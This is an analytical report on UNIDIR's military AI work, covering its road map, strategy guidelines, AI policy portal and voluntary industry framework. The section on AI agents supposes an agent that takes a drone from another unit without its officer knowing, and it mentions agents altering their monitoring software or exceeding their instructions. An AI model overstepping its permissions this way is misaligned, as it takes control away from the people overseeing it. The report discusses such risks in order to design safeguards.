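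## What does the centre's research say?

Much of the centre's research agenda comes from a road map for governments that UNIDIR published in July 2025, eleven months before the centre launched. UNIDIR has since worked on two of the road map's subjects, AI agents and the spread of AI to armed groups and other new users, and added the combination of AI with quantum technology. Its researchers based the road map and the quantum report on published studies and discussions with officials and experts, and ran no experiments. These sources are good evidence of what worries governments but weaker evidence of how AI behaves in war.

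### The 2025 road map

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) summarise the opportunities and risks of military AI and propose what governments should do about them. They call their road map "evidence-based", and most of the evidence is UNIDIR's own. Of the 19 selected publications they list, 18 are from the institute, and two of the road map's six authors wrote the other. Some of the earlier studies drew on consultations with governments, including a series of regional meetings in 2024, so the road map is a fair guide to how officials in different parts of the world see military AI. UNIDIR used much of the same wording in its submission to the Secretary-General when the General Assembly asked for views on military AI.

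Countries differ in what they count as military. Some armed forces guard borders, help the police or deliver medicine to remote areas, while others do little except prepare for and fight wars. Persi Paoli and colleagues sort operations into four groups: armed conflict, other operations that require force (such as those against pirates), support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. The distinction matters legally because international humanitarian law applies mainly in armed conflict. A face-recognition system that soldiers use at a border crossing in peacetime raises questions of human rights law instead. But an operation can move from one group to another as the violence increases, and the authors doubt that separating armed conflict from other operations is practical for much beyond legal analysis.

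They want international rules to accommodate all of these national definitions. That would make it easier for every government to join the talks, but it could also let governments agree to the same text while meaning different things by it.

The benefits they describe range from predicting which spare parts a unit will need to training soldiers against simulated enemies. Their most contentious suggestion is that AI could help armed forces obey the law. Software could use a weapon's blast radius, the population density around a target and the time of day to advise a commander on whether a strike would be lawful. It could also suggest a tactic that puts fewer civilians at risk. This would help a commander who now has to estimate these things in a hurry, but the advice would depend on the data. With an outdated map like the one reported at Minab, the software would probably count too few civilians.

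Data is also the first technical problem in the road map. Armed forces have few recorded examples of many situations that matter, and those examples may be skewed. Software trained on pictures in which most fighters are men may mistake a civilian man for a fighter. In a region where people customarily carry arms, an intelligence system from elsewhere may report ordinary villagers as threats. The road map bases these concerns partly on biases already known in civilian AI. This is reasonable, but it does not show how often military systems make such mistakes.

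A system that performs well in one place may fail in another, for example if it passed its tests in the desert but is used in snow. A country that gets a system from an ally may also get training data from the wrong terrain. Performance can change as a system takes in new data, so a single round of testing before purchase is not enough. Enemies will also try to make systems perform worse, for example by slipping false examples into the training data (data poisoning) or by altering what a sensor picks up so that the software misclassifies it (an evasion attack).

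When a system fails, nobody may be able to explain why. International humanitarian law requires states to investigate suspected violations, but an investigator who cannot trace a recommendation back to its causes will struggle to decide whether the officer, the manufacturer or the data was at fault. Persi Paoli and colleagues add that the liability of companies is an open question, because international law mainly addresses states and individuals. They do not take a side in the disagreement between governments over whether existing law is enough or AI needs new rules.

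They treat ethics more briefly, focusing mostly on bias and the objection that software should not make life-and-death decisions. UNIDIR's *Faith-Based Perspectives on AI, Security and Ethics*, which followed in October 2026, highlights common ground from an interfaith dialogue. Agreement among religious groups might increase political support for limits on such weapons, though diplomats would still have to work out those limits.

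The most dramatic risk in the road map is a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than people can step in. Suppose one country's software moves air defences in response to a drone flight. The other country's software classifies the movement as preparation for an attack and starts jamming radar, which the first system then treats as an attack. Each response might look reasonable by itself. The road map calls the scenario plausible but cites no case of it, so the warning rests on reasoning rather than observed events. It also describes a slower version, in which a commander follows a decision-support system's recommendation to act aggressively. In UNIDIR's launch interview, Geiss said he worried less about any single use of AI than about the combined effect of many.

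### The ten steps

Persi Paoli and colleagues divide their recommendations into ten steps. The first is for all UN member states, the next two are for regional organisations, and the other seven are for national governments and their armed forces:

1. Set up a UN process to discuss military AI as a whole.
2. Use bodies such as the African Union to develop measures that suit each region.
3. Start exchanges between regions.
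4. Write a national strategy on AI in security and defence.
5. Create permanent bodies to oversee defence AI and review risky projects.
6. Keep records, report malfunctions and make commanders answerable for the AI they use.
7. Improve the quality and security of military data.
8. Manage each system from design to disposal.
9. Train military personnel in what AI can and cannot do.
10. Revise doctrine, operating procedures and rules of engagement.

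In the first step, which is by far the largest, the authors want the UN process to produce common principles and, later, voluntary norms for how states develop and use military AI. They believe the principles could come fairly quickly because governments have already agreed on similar language elsewhere, including in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and in the CCW talks. This is probably right for general terms such as "safe" and "trustworthy". Those agreements are a less encouraging sign for limits on what armed forces may do, and the authors expect consensus on policy to be difficult.

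States could also use the process to agree on confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that make governments less likely to misread each other. For instance, a government might notify others before an exercise that uses AI so that they do not mistake it for preparation for war. States could also report accidents and near misses and learn from them together. Governments could still negotiate a binding treaty on a particular use, such as autonomous weapons. The authors argue that a general framework would help such talks by providing a separate place to discuss broader questions.

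They also want companies, academics and civil society to take part regularly in the UN discussions. Engineers could explain, for example, how they test whether a system works in unfamiliar conditions. Microsoft, which helps fund the research programme, would gain from this access, but the authors would leave the decisions to governments.

Several of the national steps are easy to accept. For example, a defence ministry that keeps no record of how its software performs will find it hard to fix mistakes. Others raise questions that the road map leaves open. The sixth step would make commanders responsible for AI systems just as they are for human subordinates. But a commander can question a subordinate about an order, and can often predict what a trained soldier will do. If an opaque system behaves in a way no one foresaw, holding the commander responsible may be unfair and may not make the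 next failure less likely.

The road map gives less evidence for its ten steps than for the problems it describes. All 50 of its footnotes come before the recommendations. It explains why each step should help but gives no results from a country that has tried it. It also leaves out costs and does not rank the seven national steps, so a small defence ministry that could afford only two would not learn which to choose.

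UNIDIR has continued to work on parts of the road map. Its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) cover the fourth step, and its *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) looks at what negotiators on military AI could learn from the norms for states' conduct in cyberspace.

### AI agents

In July 2025, Persi Paoli and colleagues mentioned AI agents in a single sentence, which described them as "on the horizon" and said they would make a flash war more plausible. On 5 November 2026, UNIDIR published a report on agents, *Agentic AI and International Security*. It covers what agents can do, the risks they create for international peace and security, and ways to strengthen safeguards.

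The institute had set out its view of the subject a year earlier at a New York event with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. UNIDIR's invitation, *From intelligence to agency* (2025), defined agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives and act on their own to achieve them, unlike other AI, which only processes or analyses information. The foundation's event page, also titled *From intelligence to agency* (2025), added that an agent assesses its surroundings and makes decisions based on its own goals.

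Other researchers in Geneva describe the change similarly. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), presents it as a move from a supportive tool to an "active executor" that can increasingly define courses of action for its user as well as carry them out. Agents can also interact with one another.

On a resupply mission, decision-support software might list three routes for a fuel convoy and leave an officer to choose, while an agent might receive only the goal of getting the fuel to a base by morning. It could then check the weather, assign the trucks, send a drone to photograph a bridge and change the route if the bridge looked damaged. The officer would have approved the goal but perhaps none of the steps. If the agent took the drone from a unit using it to watch for an ambush, the officer might not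 find out until later.

Human control over an agent therefore depends more on deciding what the agent may do than on approving individual actions. Mistakes can also compound. If the software misreads a shadow on the bridge as a hole, every later step will follow from that error, and the final plan may look sensible to an officer who never sees the photograph. Ulysse Richard of UNODA had raised the problem of control at the centre's June conference.

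The fuel agent selects no targets, so it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. An agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network might too. Cyber operations are a likely early use, and Global Issues, reporting on Geiss's October press conference, listed orchestrating cyber-attacks among the tasks that armed forces are giving to AI. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could fail to cover many military agents, even if they could start a crisis.

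The road map had already recommended several safeguards for military AI in general: detailed records, repeated testing, monitoring during operations and a way for a human to override the system. These could also apply to agents, but each helps with only part of the problem. Records allow an investigator to reconstruct what an agent did, but only afterwards. An override works if somebody notices the mistake in time, which is least likely when the agent is acting quickly. Testing is harder than for a system with one task, because an agent with an open-ended goal can combine its tools in ways that no tester tried.

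Limits on access are more dependable because they do not require anyone to be watching. An agent that plans fuel deliveries does not need to control weapons or change the settings of the software that monitors it. Armed forces could grant each power separately and make the agent ask for any it has not been given. Stopping to ask would slow the agent down, which removes some of the advantage that made it attractive, and a commander under pressure may be tempted to widen its permissions.

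UNIDIR based its 2025 warnings about AI agents on definitions and reasoning about speed, without any record of how agents behave in military use. The companies that build and operate agents probably have the best evidence of how often they exceed their instructions. But in the road map, Persi Paoli and colleagues proposed incident reporting only among states. If companies reported such cases too, governments could learn from failures in civilian work before a military headquarters used the same kind of agent.

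### Quantum computing and AI

In July 2026, a month after the centre's launch, UNIDIR published *Entangled Frontiers*, a primer on quantum technology and AI by UNIDIR researcher Wenting He (2026). She asked how the two technologies might improve each other and what that could mean for armed forces, drawing on two UNIDIR webinars from November 2025 and on published sources. She acknowledges that little is known and describes the military implications as "largely speculative".

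An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states and can be linked so that the state of one depends on another. This could make it much faster for some problems. But heat and electromagnetic noise easily disturb qubits. In the best superconducting machines, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of operations on a pair of qubits go wrong, while useful work in chemistry will probably require a rate of about 0.0001 per cent, at least a thousand times lower. AI can help by learning the patterns in the noise and predicting where errors will occur.

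Quantum sensors are closer to practical use, and navigation without satellites is the clearest example. The Earth's magnetic field varies slightly from place to place, and a quantum magnetometer can measure these variations. It also picks up a lot of interference, so AI filters that out and matches the remaining signal to a magnetic map. The crew of an aircraft or ship can then tell where they are even if an enemy is jamming satellite signals. Wenting He expects this to be among the first military uses. The same kind of sensor could also help an enemy find vehicles designed to avoid detection, so it is hard to say which side would benefit more.

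Quantum computers are much further from being useful to AI. Quantum machine learning might handle some problems with small datasets and heavy computation better than ordinary methods. But no real-world demonstration has shown it outperforming the best conventional AI, and moving large datasets in and out of a quantum machine is slow. Wenting He expects hybrid systems for the foreseeable future, in which an ordinary computer does most of the computation and passes particular calculations to a quantum processor. Possible military uses include coordinating drone swarms and both attacking and defending computer networks.

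Her most original argument is about accountability. After a mistaken strike, investigators can study a conventional AI system by reading its logs, freezing the model and replaying the situation. These methods are imperfect but useful. Measuring a quantum state destroys it, so investigators might be unable to recover the calculation that led a quantum system to classify someone as a combatant. Quantum processes are also probabilistic, so the same input can produce different outputs.

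The problem is real but may be smaller than it sounds. In a hybrid system, the ordinary computer could still record the quantum processor's inputs and outputs. Investigators could also repeat the calculation many times to see how often it gave the fatal answer. They would not recover the original quantum state, but they could learn whether the result was typical or a rare accident. Armed forces would have to keep the necessary records from the start, so the issue is worth raising before anyone builds such systems.

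The primer's evidence is uneven, ranging from papers in scientific journals to articles from the trade press and management consultants. Wenting He writes that AI-assisted magnetic navigation is entering the market, based on information from Stefan Leichenauer, an executive at SandboxAQ, which develops such systems. Leichenauer was also one of the draft's five outside reviewers, all of whom had spoken at the webinars. People with direct experience are valuable reviewers in a new field, but an expert who had not taken part in the webinars might have questioned more of the assumptions.

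Wenting He proposes no rules because the technology and the policy debate are both at an early stage. She recommends monitoring developments continuously and training people to understand the technical, military and legal sides. Her restraint is sensible, and AI agents and commercial drones are much more urgent for a government with few specialists.

### How AI spreads

In arms control, proliferation means the spread of weapons to more countries or groups. UNIDIR applies the idea to AI in its project *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*. The first phase was technical research and case studies. For the second phase, in 2026, the institute planned to examine whether export controls and arms control agreements could limit the spread of dangerous AI, and then make recommendations.

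Researchers presented some of the early work at UN headquarters on 28 October 2025. UNIDIR's programme for the event, *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025), argued that earlier discussion had mostly been about autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands and had neglected the wider spread of AI. The two case studies covered autonomous weapons, including the conversion of commercial drones to military use, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

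The two cases call for different kinds of control. A drone is a physical object that someone has to make and ship, even if the buyer later adds a camera and target-recognition software. A language model is a set of files. The most important file contains its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model, and once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

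Weights are only one of the things that can spread. The Stockholm institute SIPRI divides model development into four steps: choosing the model's purpose, preparing training data, selecting the learning method and training the model. Someone could transfer the data or the method without the finished model, and an experienced engineer could take much of the necessary skill to a new employer. Chips also matter because training and running large models require a lot of computing power.

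Export controls suit some technologies better than others. Governments list military and dual-use goods and require a licence for items that meet certain technical specifications. This works for machine tools, whose precision inspectors can measure, and it can work for chips. A dangerous model is much harder to specify, because the same model might summarise medical records for one user and sort intercepted messages for another. Users can also download a model without a customs check, and can retrain a harmless one for a new purpose after it has crossed the border.

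Controls on chips have a weakness too. If capable models keep getting cheaper to run, controls on the most powerful chips will stop fewer users. Persi Paoli and colleagues noted in the road map that cheap open models such as DeepSeek-R1 challenge the idea that advanced AI needs enormous resources, although DeepSeek-R1's value to armed forces had yet to be assessed. They also acknowledged a concern that limits on open models could be unfair. Countries without large AI companies would have the most to lose from such limits.

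UNIDIR said the second phase would look at alternatives such as exchanges of information between governments, and at gaps in national law enforcement. Jurisdiction is an obvious difficulty, because a developer in one country may publish a model on a server in a second, and an armed group in a third may download it. The first government may have no law against publication, the second may not know what is on the server, and the third may not control the territory where the group operates. Exchanging information could help the three governments notice the problem, but they would still need laws that allow them to act.

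Case studies suit this stage of the work because they can show how a technology spreads and where a government might intervene, though they cannot show how common each route is. Researchers would need records of seizures, investigations or attacks to measure that, which police and intelligence agencies often keep secret.

### Misuse by armed groups

The initiative on armed groups that Geiss described in October 2026 deals with some of the same problems from the users' side. In his remarks to reporters about how such groups already use AI, he described a concern and a direction for the work, but the remarks are not enough to judge how widespread that use is or how much difference AI has made.

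In the road map, Persi Paoli and colleagues identified two ways armed groups could obtain AI. The groups could adapt commercial or freely available tools, or acquire military systems through theft or illegal sales. The researchers' main proposal was to manage military systems throughout their lives, with strict procedures for retiring them. Wiping the software from old drones before disposing of them, for example, makes it harder for armed groups to acquire military AI, but it doesn't stop them from downloading a public model or buying a drone in a shop.

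The new initiative will be most useful if it separates cases where AI gives a group a new ability from cases where it only saves time. A group that uses a chatbot to translate propaganda could have hired a translator, but one that fits cheap drones with software to find vehicles after the drones lose their radio links may gain an ability it could not easily have bought before. The second case deserves more attention from governments, even if the first is far more common.

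## What practical help does it give governments?

The centre offers governments a guide to writing a national strategy on military AI, a lexicon of AI terms, an online portal of national policies, and training. These fall under its action pillar, though much of the work is older than the centre. UNIDIR opened the portal in 2023 and published a draft of the strategy guide in 2024. The tools matter most to governments with few AI specialists and no settled policy. Irma Arguello of NPSGlobal, an Argentine foundation, argued in June 2026 that states need the practical capacity to "know what they acquire" and to judge whether they can use it responsibly, and that affirming that international law applies to military AI is not enough.

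### The strategy guidelines

On 19 October 2026 UNIDIR published its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security and Defence*. Such a strategy sets out what a country wants from AI in its armed forces and security services, which uses it allows and who is responsible for them. Many countries have a general AI strategy, but most exclude or barely mention security and defence, according to UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024).

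Yasmin Afina wrote the draft after reviewing published national strategies and guides from other fields, including one on national cybersecurity strategies. In early 2024 UNIDIR also held four focus groups with officials from all five of the UN's regional groups, and consulted companies, academics and civil society. The draft is therefore unlikely to reflect only rich countries' concerns. But few countries had a defence AI strategy to learn from, so the consultations could not show which advice works.

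The first half of the draft covers procedure. It has 19 steps for writing and adopting a strategy, from setting goals to deciding whether to publish the result, and ten more for carrying it out and reviewing it. The second half covers 12 topics, from the quality of data to emergency planning. Together they give a government a long list of questions to answer:

- The technical questions include whether the training data suits the country, how accurate a system must be, and whether its users can trace how it reached a result.
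- The legal questions start with humanitarian law and human rights law but extend to the law of the sea, outer space and refugees. UNIDIR points out that governments have not agreed on how international law applies to AI, so each has to work out its own interpretation.
- The political questions include which ministry leads, whether the public and parliament will support the strategy, and how far the country can depend on foreign suppliers.

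UNIDIR does not intend the draft to be prescriptive, and most of its recommendations are things a state "should consider". This makes the document acceptable to almost any government but less useful to a small one. Like the 2025 road map, the draft does not rank its recommendations. It also suggests a coordinating body, an oversight body, an independent body to review technology transfers, a licensing body for some sales and an emergency response team, which is more than a ministry with three AI specialists could staff.

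UNIDIR launched the draft at a First Committee side event on 25 October 2024 and invited comments from governments and others. UNIDIR's short summary of the final version fits the draft equally well, though two years of comments have probably changed some details. The draft's most obvious gap was AI agents, which were not among its 12 topics and are now one of the centre's research priorities.

### An illustration: buying a decision-support system

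Suppose a mid-sized country with no defence AI strategy wants to buy a decision-support system from a foreign company. The army would use it to sort drone footage from a mountainous border and rank possible targets. The country and its figures are invented. The steps follow the 2024 draft guidelines, and the final version may differ in places.

For the first assessment, the defence ministry sets up a working group of officers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists, and consults the foreign and interior ministries and the intelligence agencies. The group has to define what the system is for. It might allow the software to rank military vehicles but not to propose individual people as targets. The draft supports this kind of limit, because UNIDIR wants a strategy to state which uses are permissible, which are not, and why. The group also considers what would happen if the seller's government stopped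 software updates during a war. It then publishes a short strategy and keeps a fuller version secret, one of the options in the draft.

Completing all 19 steps could take years. A ministry that feels threatened by a neighbour would probably start talking to sellers long before then, and the strategy might justify a choice the ministry had already made.

When buying a system, the ministry writes its legal, ethical and operational requirements into the tender. Because the product comes from abroad, the draft recommends a local acceptance test and a way to report problems to the seller before and after the sale. The ministry could also ask for features that help users understand each of the system's recommendations. For comparison, it could consult a February 2026 report with data on which assurances matter most when buying different kinds of military AI (UNIDIR, 2026). The voluntary Industry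 Framework may also help, since UNIDIR (2026) says it gives governments more clarity on responsible procurement.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined it to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. The draft recommends legal reviews for AI outside weapons as well, which would cover software that only gives advice, even if a seller argues that Article 36 does not apply to it. In this case, the lawyers would ask whether an officer who receives a recommendation has enough time and information to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. They would repeat the review after any update that changed how the system performs.

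The ministry tests the system on footage from its own border, including snow, poor light and deliberate attempts to fool the software. UNIDIR advises states to keep test data separate from training data and to be careful about giving developers access to the test data, because a developer who has seen it can tune the product to pass the test.

The ministry also has to decide what counts as a good test result. Suppose the seller advertises 95 per cent accuracy, and the tests confirm that the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of military vehicles and 95 per cent of civilian ones. If 1,000 vehicles use the border road and 50 are military, the software will flag about 48 military vehicles and 48 civilian ones, so half of the vehicles on its target list will be civilian even though the advertised figure is true. The draft calls for accuracy benchmarks but gives no number, so the ministry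 must choose one and work out how many false alarms its officers can realistically catch.

UNIDIR wants training to teach users a system's technical limits, the law that applies to it, and who oversees its use. These officers probably most need to learn that half of the vehicles on the list are civilian. They also need practice in rejecting recommendations. Trainers could plant errors in an exercise and see who finds them.

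The army introduces the system in phases, perhaps starting with one unit that uses it only for surveillance. An oversight body with its own budget audits the records and studies incidents. If it finds that officers approve nearly every recommendation within seconds, their review has become a formality. The draft would help the country discover this, but it does not specify how bad the results must be before the army has to stop using the system. The ministry would be wise to settle that before it signs the contract, while stopping is still easy.

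### The AI security lexicon

UNIDIR wants the lexicon to give the different communities working on AI and security a shared vocabulary. It did not list the lexicon's terms in its First Committee programme.

These communities often misunderstand each other. UNODA (2026), in a summary of a panel discussion on military AI, reported that they give the same word different meanings and use different words for the same thing. Some panellists said engineers narrow a definition until they can measure it, while lawyers and diplomats may deliberately leave room for interpretation. Engineers also disagree among themselves, and some panellists observed that parts of the AI community had given new meanings to older terms from safety engineering, including "safety".

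When delegates argue about the definition of "human control", for example, they are really arguing about what to ban. An engineer may think a person controls a drone if the stop button works, while a lawyer may think that person needs enough time and information to judge the likely harm to civilians. Suppose one government proposes a rule that requires human control, and another asks whether one operator watching 20 drones would satisfy it. If so, the rule may change very little, but if not, it may prohibit something that an army has already bought.

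UNIDIR's 2024 draft avoids choosing one standard by listing "human control, judgment, oversight or involvement" as alternatives for a state to ensure "when appropriate". Governments with opposing views can all accept that wording, but a ministry buying software still has to choose which to require, because "involvement" could mean only that someone pressed a button.

A lexicon can clear up confusion but cannot settle a disagreement about policy. India's RRU Centre for International Law takes this into account in its *Lexicon*, which records the meanings that states give to key terms in expert talks, on the grounds that different readings often reflect states' underlying positions and strategic preferences. This approach would suit UNIDIR too, because it could lose one side's trust by adopting the other's meaning of "human control". An entry would help diplomats more if it gave the main meanings,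 named the governments that use each one and explained what each would allow.

Governments sometimes agree on a text because each can read it in its own way, and a good lexicon would make that harder. This might be a loss for a political declaration, but if soldiers have to follow a rule, it is better to find the disagreement before adopting it.

### The portal of national policies

UNIDIR launched its AI Policy Portal in May 2023. It has a profile for each of the 193 UN member states and for selected intergovernmental organisations and other initiatives, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* (2023). *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), a similar database from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. UNIDIR's broader coverage helps diplomats check what a small country has published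 before they meet its delegation.

The portal may have less on military AI than readers would expect from the number of profiles. A country may have a detailed plan for AI in schools and hospitals but nothing on its army. The portal can only collect what governments make public, and they often classify their most important defence documents. Users can help keep the profiles accurate through a feedback mechanism.

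The programme that maintains the portal has a similar mix of supporters to UNIDIR as a whole. UNIDIR's factsheet *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* (2024) lists Russia, seven European governments and Microsoft as its supporters.

In autumn 2026 UNIDIR renamed its portal the AI, Peace and Security Portal and gave it a new web address. UNIDIR's website switched to the new name between 19 October and 22 November. One link under the new name still led to the old address, which suggests that UNIDIR renamed the existing portal instead of building a second one. The new name matches the centre's and suggests a narrower subject than AI policy in general. If UNIDIR also narrows the contents, it could spend more time on defence policies, which are harder to find elsewhere.

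### Training and the Women in AI Fellowship

The Women in AI Fellowship teaches women diplomats about the policy, legal and technical sides of AI in Geneva every year. UNIDIR created it to counter the "chronic under-representation of women in international security processes" (UNIDIR, 2026). A diplomat who understands how developers test a system can question a company's claims about it, and may use that knowledge for decades in different posts. But she may also move to a post unrelated to AI, so her ministry is less certain to benefit than she is. The fellowship's effect on international security talks will depend on how many places it offers and whether they go to countries that have no other way to train their diplomats.

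UNIDIR also trains officials in their own countries. From 24 to 26 November 2026, it held a workshop on AI and cybersecurity in Putrajaya with Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency, according to UNIDIR (2026). A national workshop reaches fewer countries than a course in Geneva, but it can gather the people who will later have to work together.

UNIDIR also wrote a briefing note for governments that were preparing their views on military AI for the Secretary-General. It offered background, points to consider and a reading list based partly on UNIDIR's own research. This saves time for a foreign ministry with no specialist. But some of the views governments send to the UN may then echo UNIDIR's, so the institute should be careful about treating them as independent support for its ideas.

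### Who uses these tools?

The clearest documented user of the portal is UNIDIR itself, which took much of the material for the draft guidelines from it. UNIDIR's announcements of the portal and the guidelines include no figures for visitors, downloads or governments that have used either resource to write a strategy.

Some governments have at least shown interest. The programme for the 2024 launch of UNIDIR's draft *Guidelines for the development of national strategies on AI* lists speakers from France, Singapore and Kenya's defence ministry. The Kenyan speaker, Major Jamal Mohamed Hassan, returned to the subject at the centre's conference in June 2026, but neither appearance shows that Kenya used the guidelines. The briefing note did not lead to a large response to the Secretary-General's request, although some of the 31 states that replied may have relied on it.

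The final guidelines were less than seven weeks old in early December 2026, too recent for any government to have worked through them. The draft had been available for two years, long enough for a few countries to have used it. To learn more than a download count can show, UNIDIR could ask them which steps they followed, which they skipped and whether the draft changed what they bought.

### Does guidance make it easier to buy military AI?

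One objection to this kind of help is that it can legitimise buying AI. A minister who has followed UN guidelines can tell parliament that the country is buying AI responsibly, even if the ministry never seriously considered not buying it. Parts of the draft support this concern. UNIDIR lists mobilising money, staff and technology among the benefits of a strategy, and advises states to offer incentives for research and development in AI for security and defence. UNIDIR's stated aim is responsible innovation, but an army could use these passages to ask for a larger budget.

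The usual reply is that governments buy military AI anyway, so it is better that they do it carefully. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid adoption in the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and India. France, for example, did not need UNIDIR's advice to start. It presented a defence AI strategy in 2019, set up an agency for the subject in 2024 and plans to invest €2 billion by 2030. The study is preliminary work by University of Pennsylvania students, and UNIDIR commissioned it, but there is little doubt that adoption is rapid.

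The reply is convincing for these six countries, which are all major military powers. It is weaker for the mid-sized country in the illustration, which might still decide to wait, buy something simpler or do without. Countries like this also need the guidelines most, so UNIDIR's advice could affect their decision either way.

How much the guidelines help governments depends largely on whether they make it practical for a ministry to refuse a system. The draft allows for prohibitions and recommends tests that could expose a bad product, but it never requires a ministry to decide whether to abandon the purchase. UNIDIR could add that decision after the acceptance test and ask governments to define in advance what counts as failure. If a ministry then rejected a system, that would be better evidence that the guidelines work than strategies that cite them.

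## What does it ask of companies that make military AI?

A ministry that follows UNIDIR's strategy guidelines can test and refuse a product, but by then the supplier has made most of the choices that determine how well it works. UNIDIR is therefore also writing the Industry Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies. As of October 2026, it had explained the framework's purpose and legal sources but was still developing the guidelines and consulting companies about them.

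### Why UNIDIR addresses companies

Geiss said at his October press conference that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military AI is reliable, predictable and able to operate in line with international law, ABC News reported. Khotcholava (2026) added in a UNIDIR commentary, *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, that companies make these decisions long before deployment, so governments also need a shared framework for industry.

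*Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) gives examples of such choices: the training data, the level of autonomy, the test conditions and the decision threshold, which is the point at which software classifies something as a target. An officer who sees only the resulting list of targets cannot tell whether an engineer set the threshold too low.

Suppliers often stay involved after the sale. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates during use, especially where armed forces lack the skills to manage them alone. This can put suppliers in danger, because their staff and property may in some circumstances become lawful targets. Earlier in 2026, Iran struck Amazon cloud data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that also provided civilian services. Companies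 new to defence therefore have their own reasons to want clear guidance.

### An unfinished framework

The project's web page, UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), is dated 29 January. A week later, UNIDIR and its partner, the UN human rights office (OHCHR), presented the framework at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain. UNIDIR reported that they had "launched" the framework, but in the same report it appealed for collaborators to help develop it. The project had started, but the guidelines were still to come.

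UNIDIR planned to include subcontractors and investors in its October consultations in New York, which suggests it wants the framework to reach well beyond large arms manufacturers. A subcontractor may write the most important code, and an investor can decide whether a start-up has enough time and money to test its code.

The named contributors are Hitachi America, the Japan Defense Technology Foundation and Microsoft, which also helps fund UNIDIR. UNIDIR says that others have chosen not to appear on the public list, and that contributing implies no endorsement or binding commitment. Before the presentation in A Coruña, UNIDIR and OHCHR also met companies privately, under a rule that lets participants repeat what they hear but not who said it. They discussed how people could misuse military AI and gaps in the evidence that it works as intended.

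Companies may speak more openly about failures when their competitors cannot quote them. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which companies influenced the guidelines. UNIDIR could reduce this problem by publishing a draft and the comments it receives.

### What UNIDIR has said about the contents

UNIDIR plans a set of principles with practical guidelines for applying them. It describes industry's role as covering design, data, testing, and maintenance and support after deployment. The principles would give companies a common baseline for responsible conduct, which governments could also use when they buy AI or work with a supplier. In February, UNIDIR's project page included no individual guidelines and no deadline.

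International humanitarian law, one of the framework's two main legal sources, primarily binds states and gives little guidance on how to write software, so UNIDIR wants to translate it into practical measures. For example, the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians could become a guideline that developers test their software on buses and ambulances and report those errors separately, because they might not show up in an average accuracy figure.

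The other source is human rights, mainly through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company should find out what harm its products and business relationships could cause, try to prevent it, and report on what it has done. UNIDIR also draws on OHCHR's B-Tech Project, which applies the principles to technology companies. The Guiding Principles address companies directly and apply in peacetime, when much of the design work happens.

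The principles are not legally binding, but human rights law is. In June, the London-based charity Privacy International told governments in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that this law already applies throughout an AI system's life, including its development, in peace and in war. Human rights obligations fall mainly on states, so a government that relies on a voluntary framework alone may be neglecting its own duties.

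### An illustration: a component inside a targeting system

Suppose a small firm sells software that recognises vehicles in aerial images. A larger defence company builds it into a targeting system, which it sells to an army. The firms and figures are fictional. UNIDIR has not published a division of duties for such a case, so the division below is an interpretation of the framework's sources.

The component gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning a closer resemblance to a military vehicle. The small firm advises customers to classify a vehicle as military only if it scores above 0.9. In the firm's tests at this threshold, the component correctly identified 70 of every 100 military vehicles and mislabelled 2 of every 100 civilian ones.

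The larger company expects the army to complain about missed targets, so it lowers the threshold to 0.6. The system now catches 95 of every 100 military vehicles but mislabels 15 of every 100 civilian ones as military. On a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles, the number wrongly put on the target list rises from 20 to 150.

The code works as written, and each firm can blame the other. The small firm did not choose the new threshold, and the larger company may never have seen the test results behind the old one. A useful framework would settle in advance what each of them, and the army, has to do:

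| | Test | Document | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | The component, on varied images and at several thresholds | Training data, error rates and untested conditions | The larger company, about known limits and every update |
| Larger company | The whole system, with the army's cameras and officers | The threshold it chose and why | The army, about likely errors; the small firm, about failures |
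| Army | The system, independently and where it will operate | Its legal review and its officers' decisions | Both companies, when the system fails |

The larger company has the greater duty to test because it knows both the component and its purpose. The small firm cannot test a system it has never seen, but it can ask what the customer is building. If it sold the software for traffic monitoring and then learns that an army is using it to find targets, it should at least say that it never tested the software for that.

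Warnings about failures are probably the hardest part. If the army classifies failures as secret, the small firm will keep selling systems with the same flaw to others. A contract could require the army to tell the firm the type of error without revealing the operation. Bruun and Goussac suggest contracts that require suppliers to give the army information relevant to humanitarian law, with independent tests by the armed forces or a trusted third party.

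Even if both companies do everything in the table, the army remains responsible for obeying the law. A system that works well on an empty desert road may be unlawful to use in a crowded town.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the illustration, the army wants its suppliers to be careful. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, disputed whether a supplier could forbid uses that its customer considered lawful.

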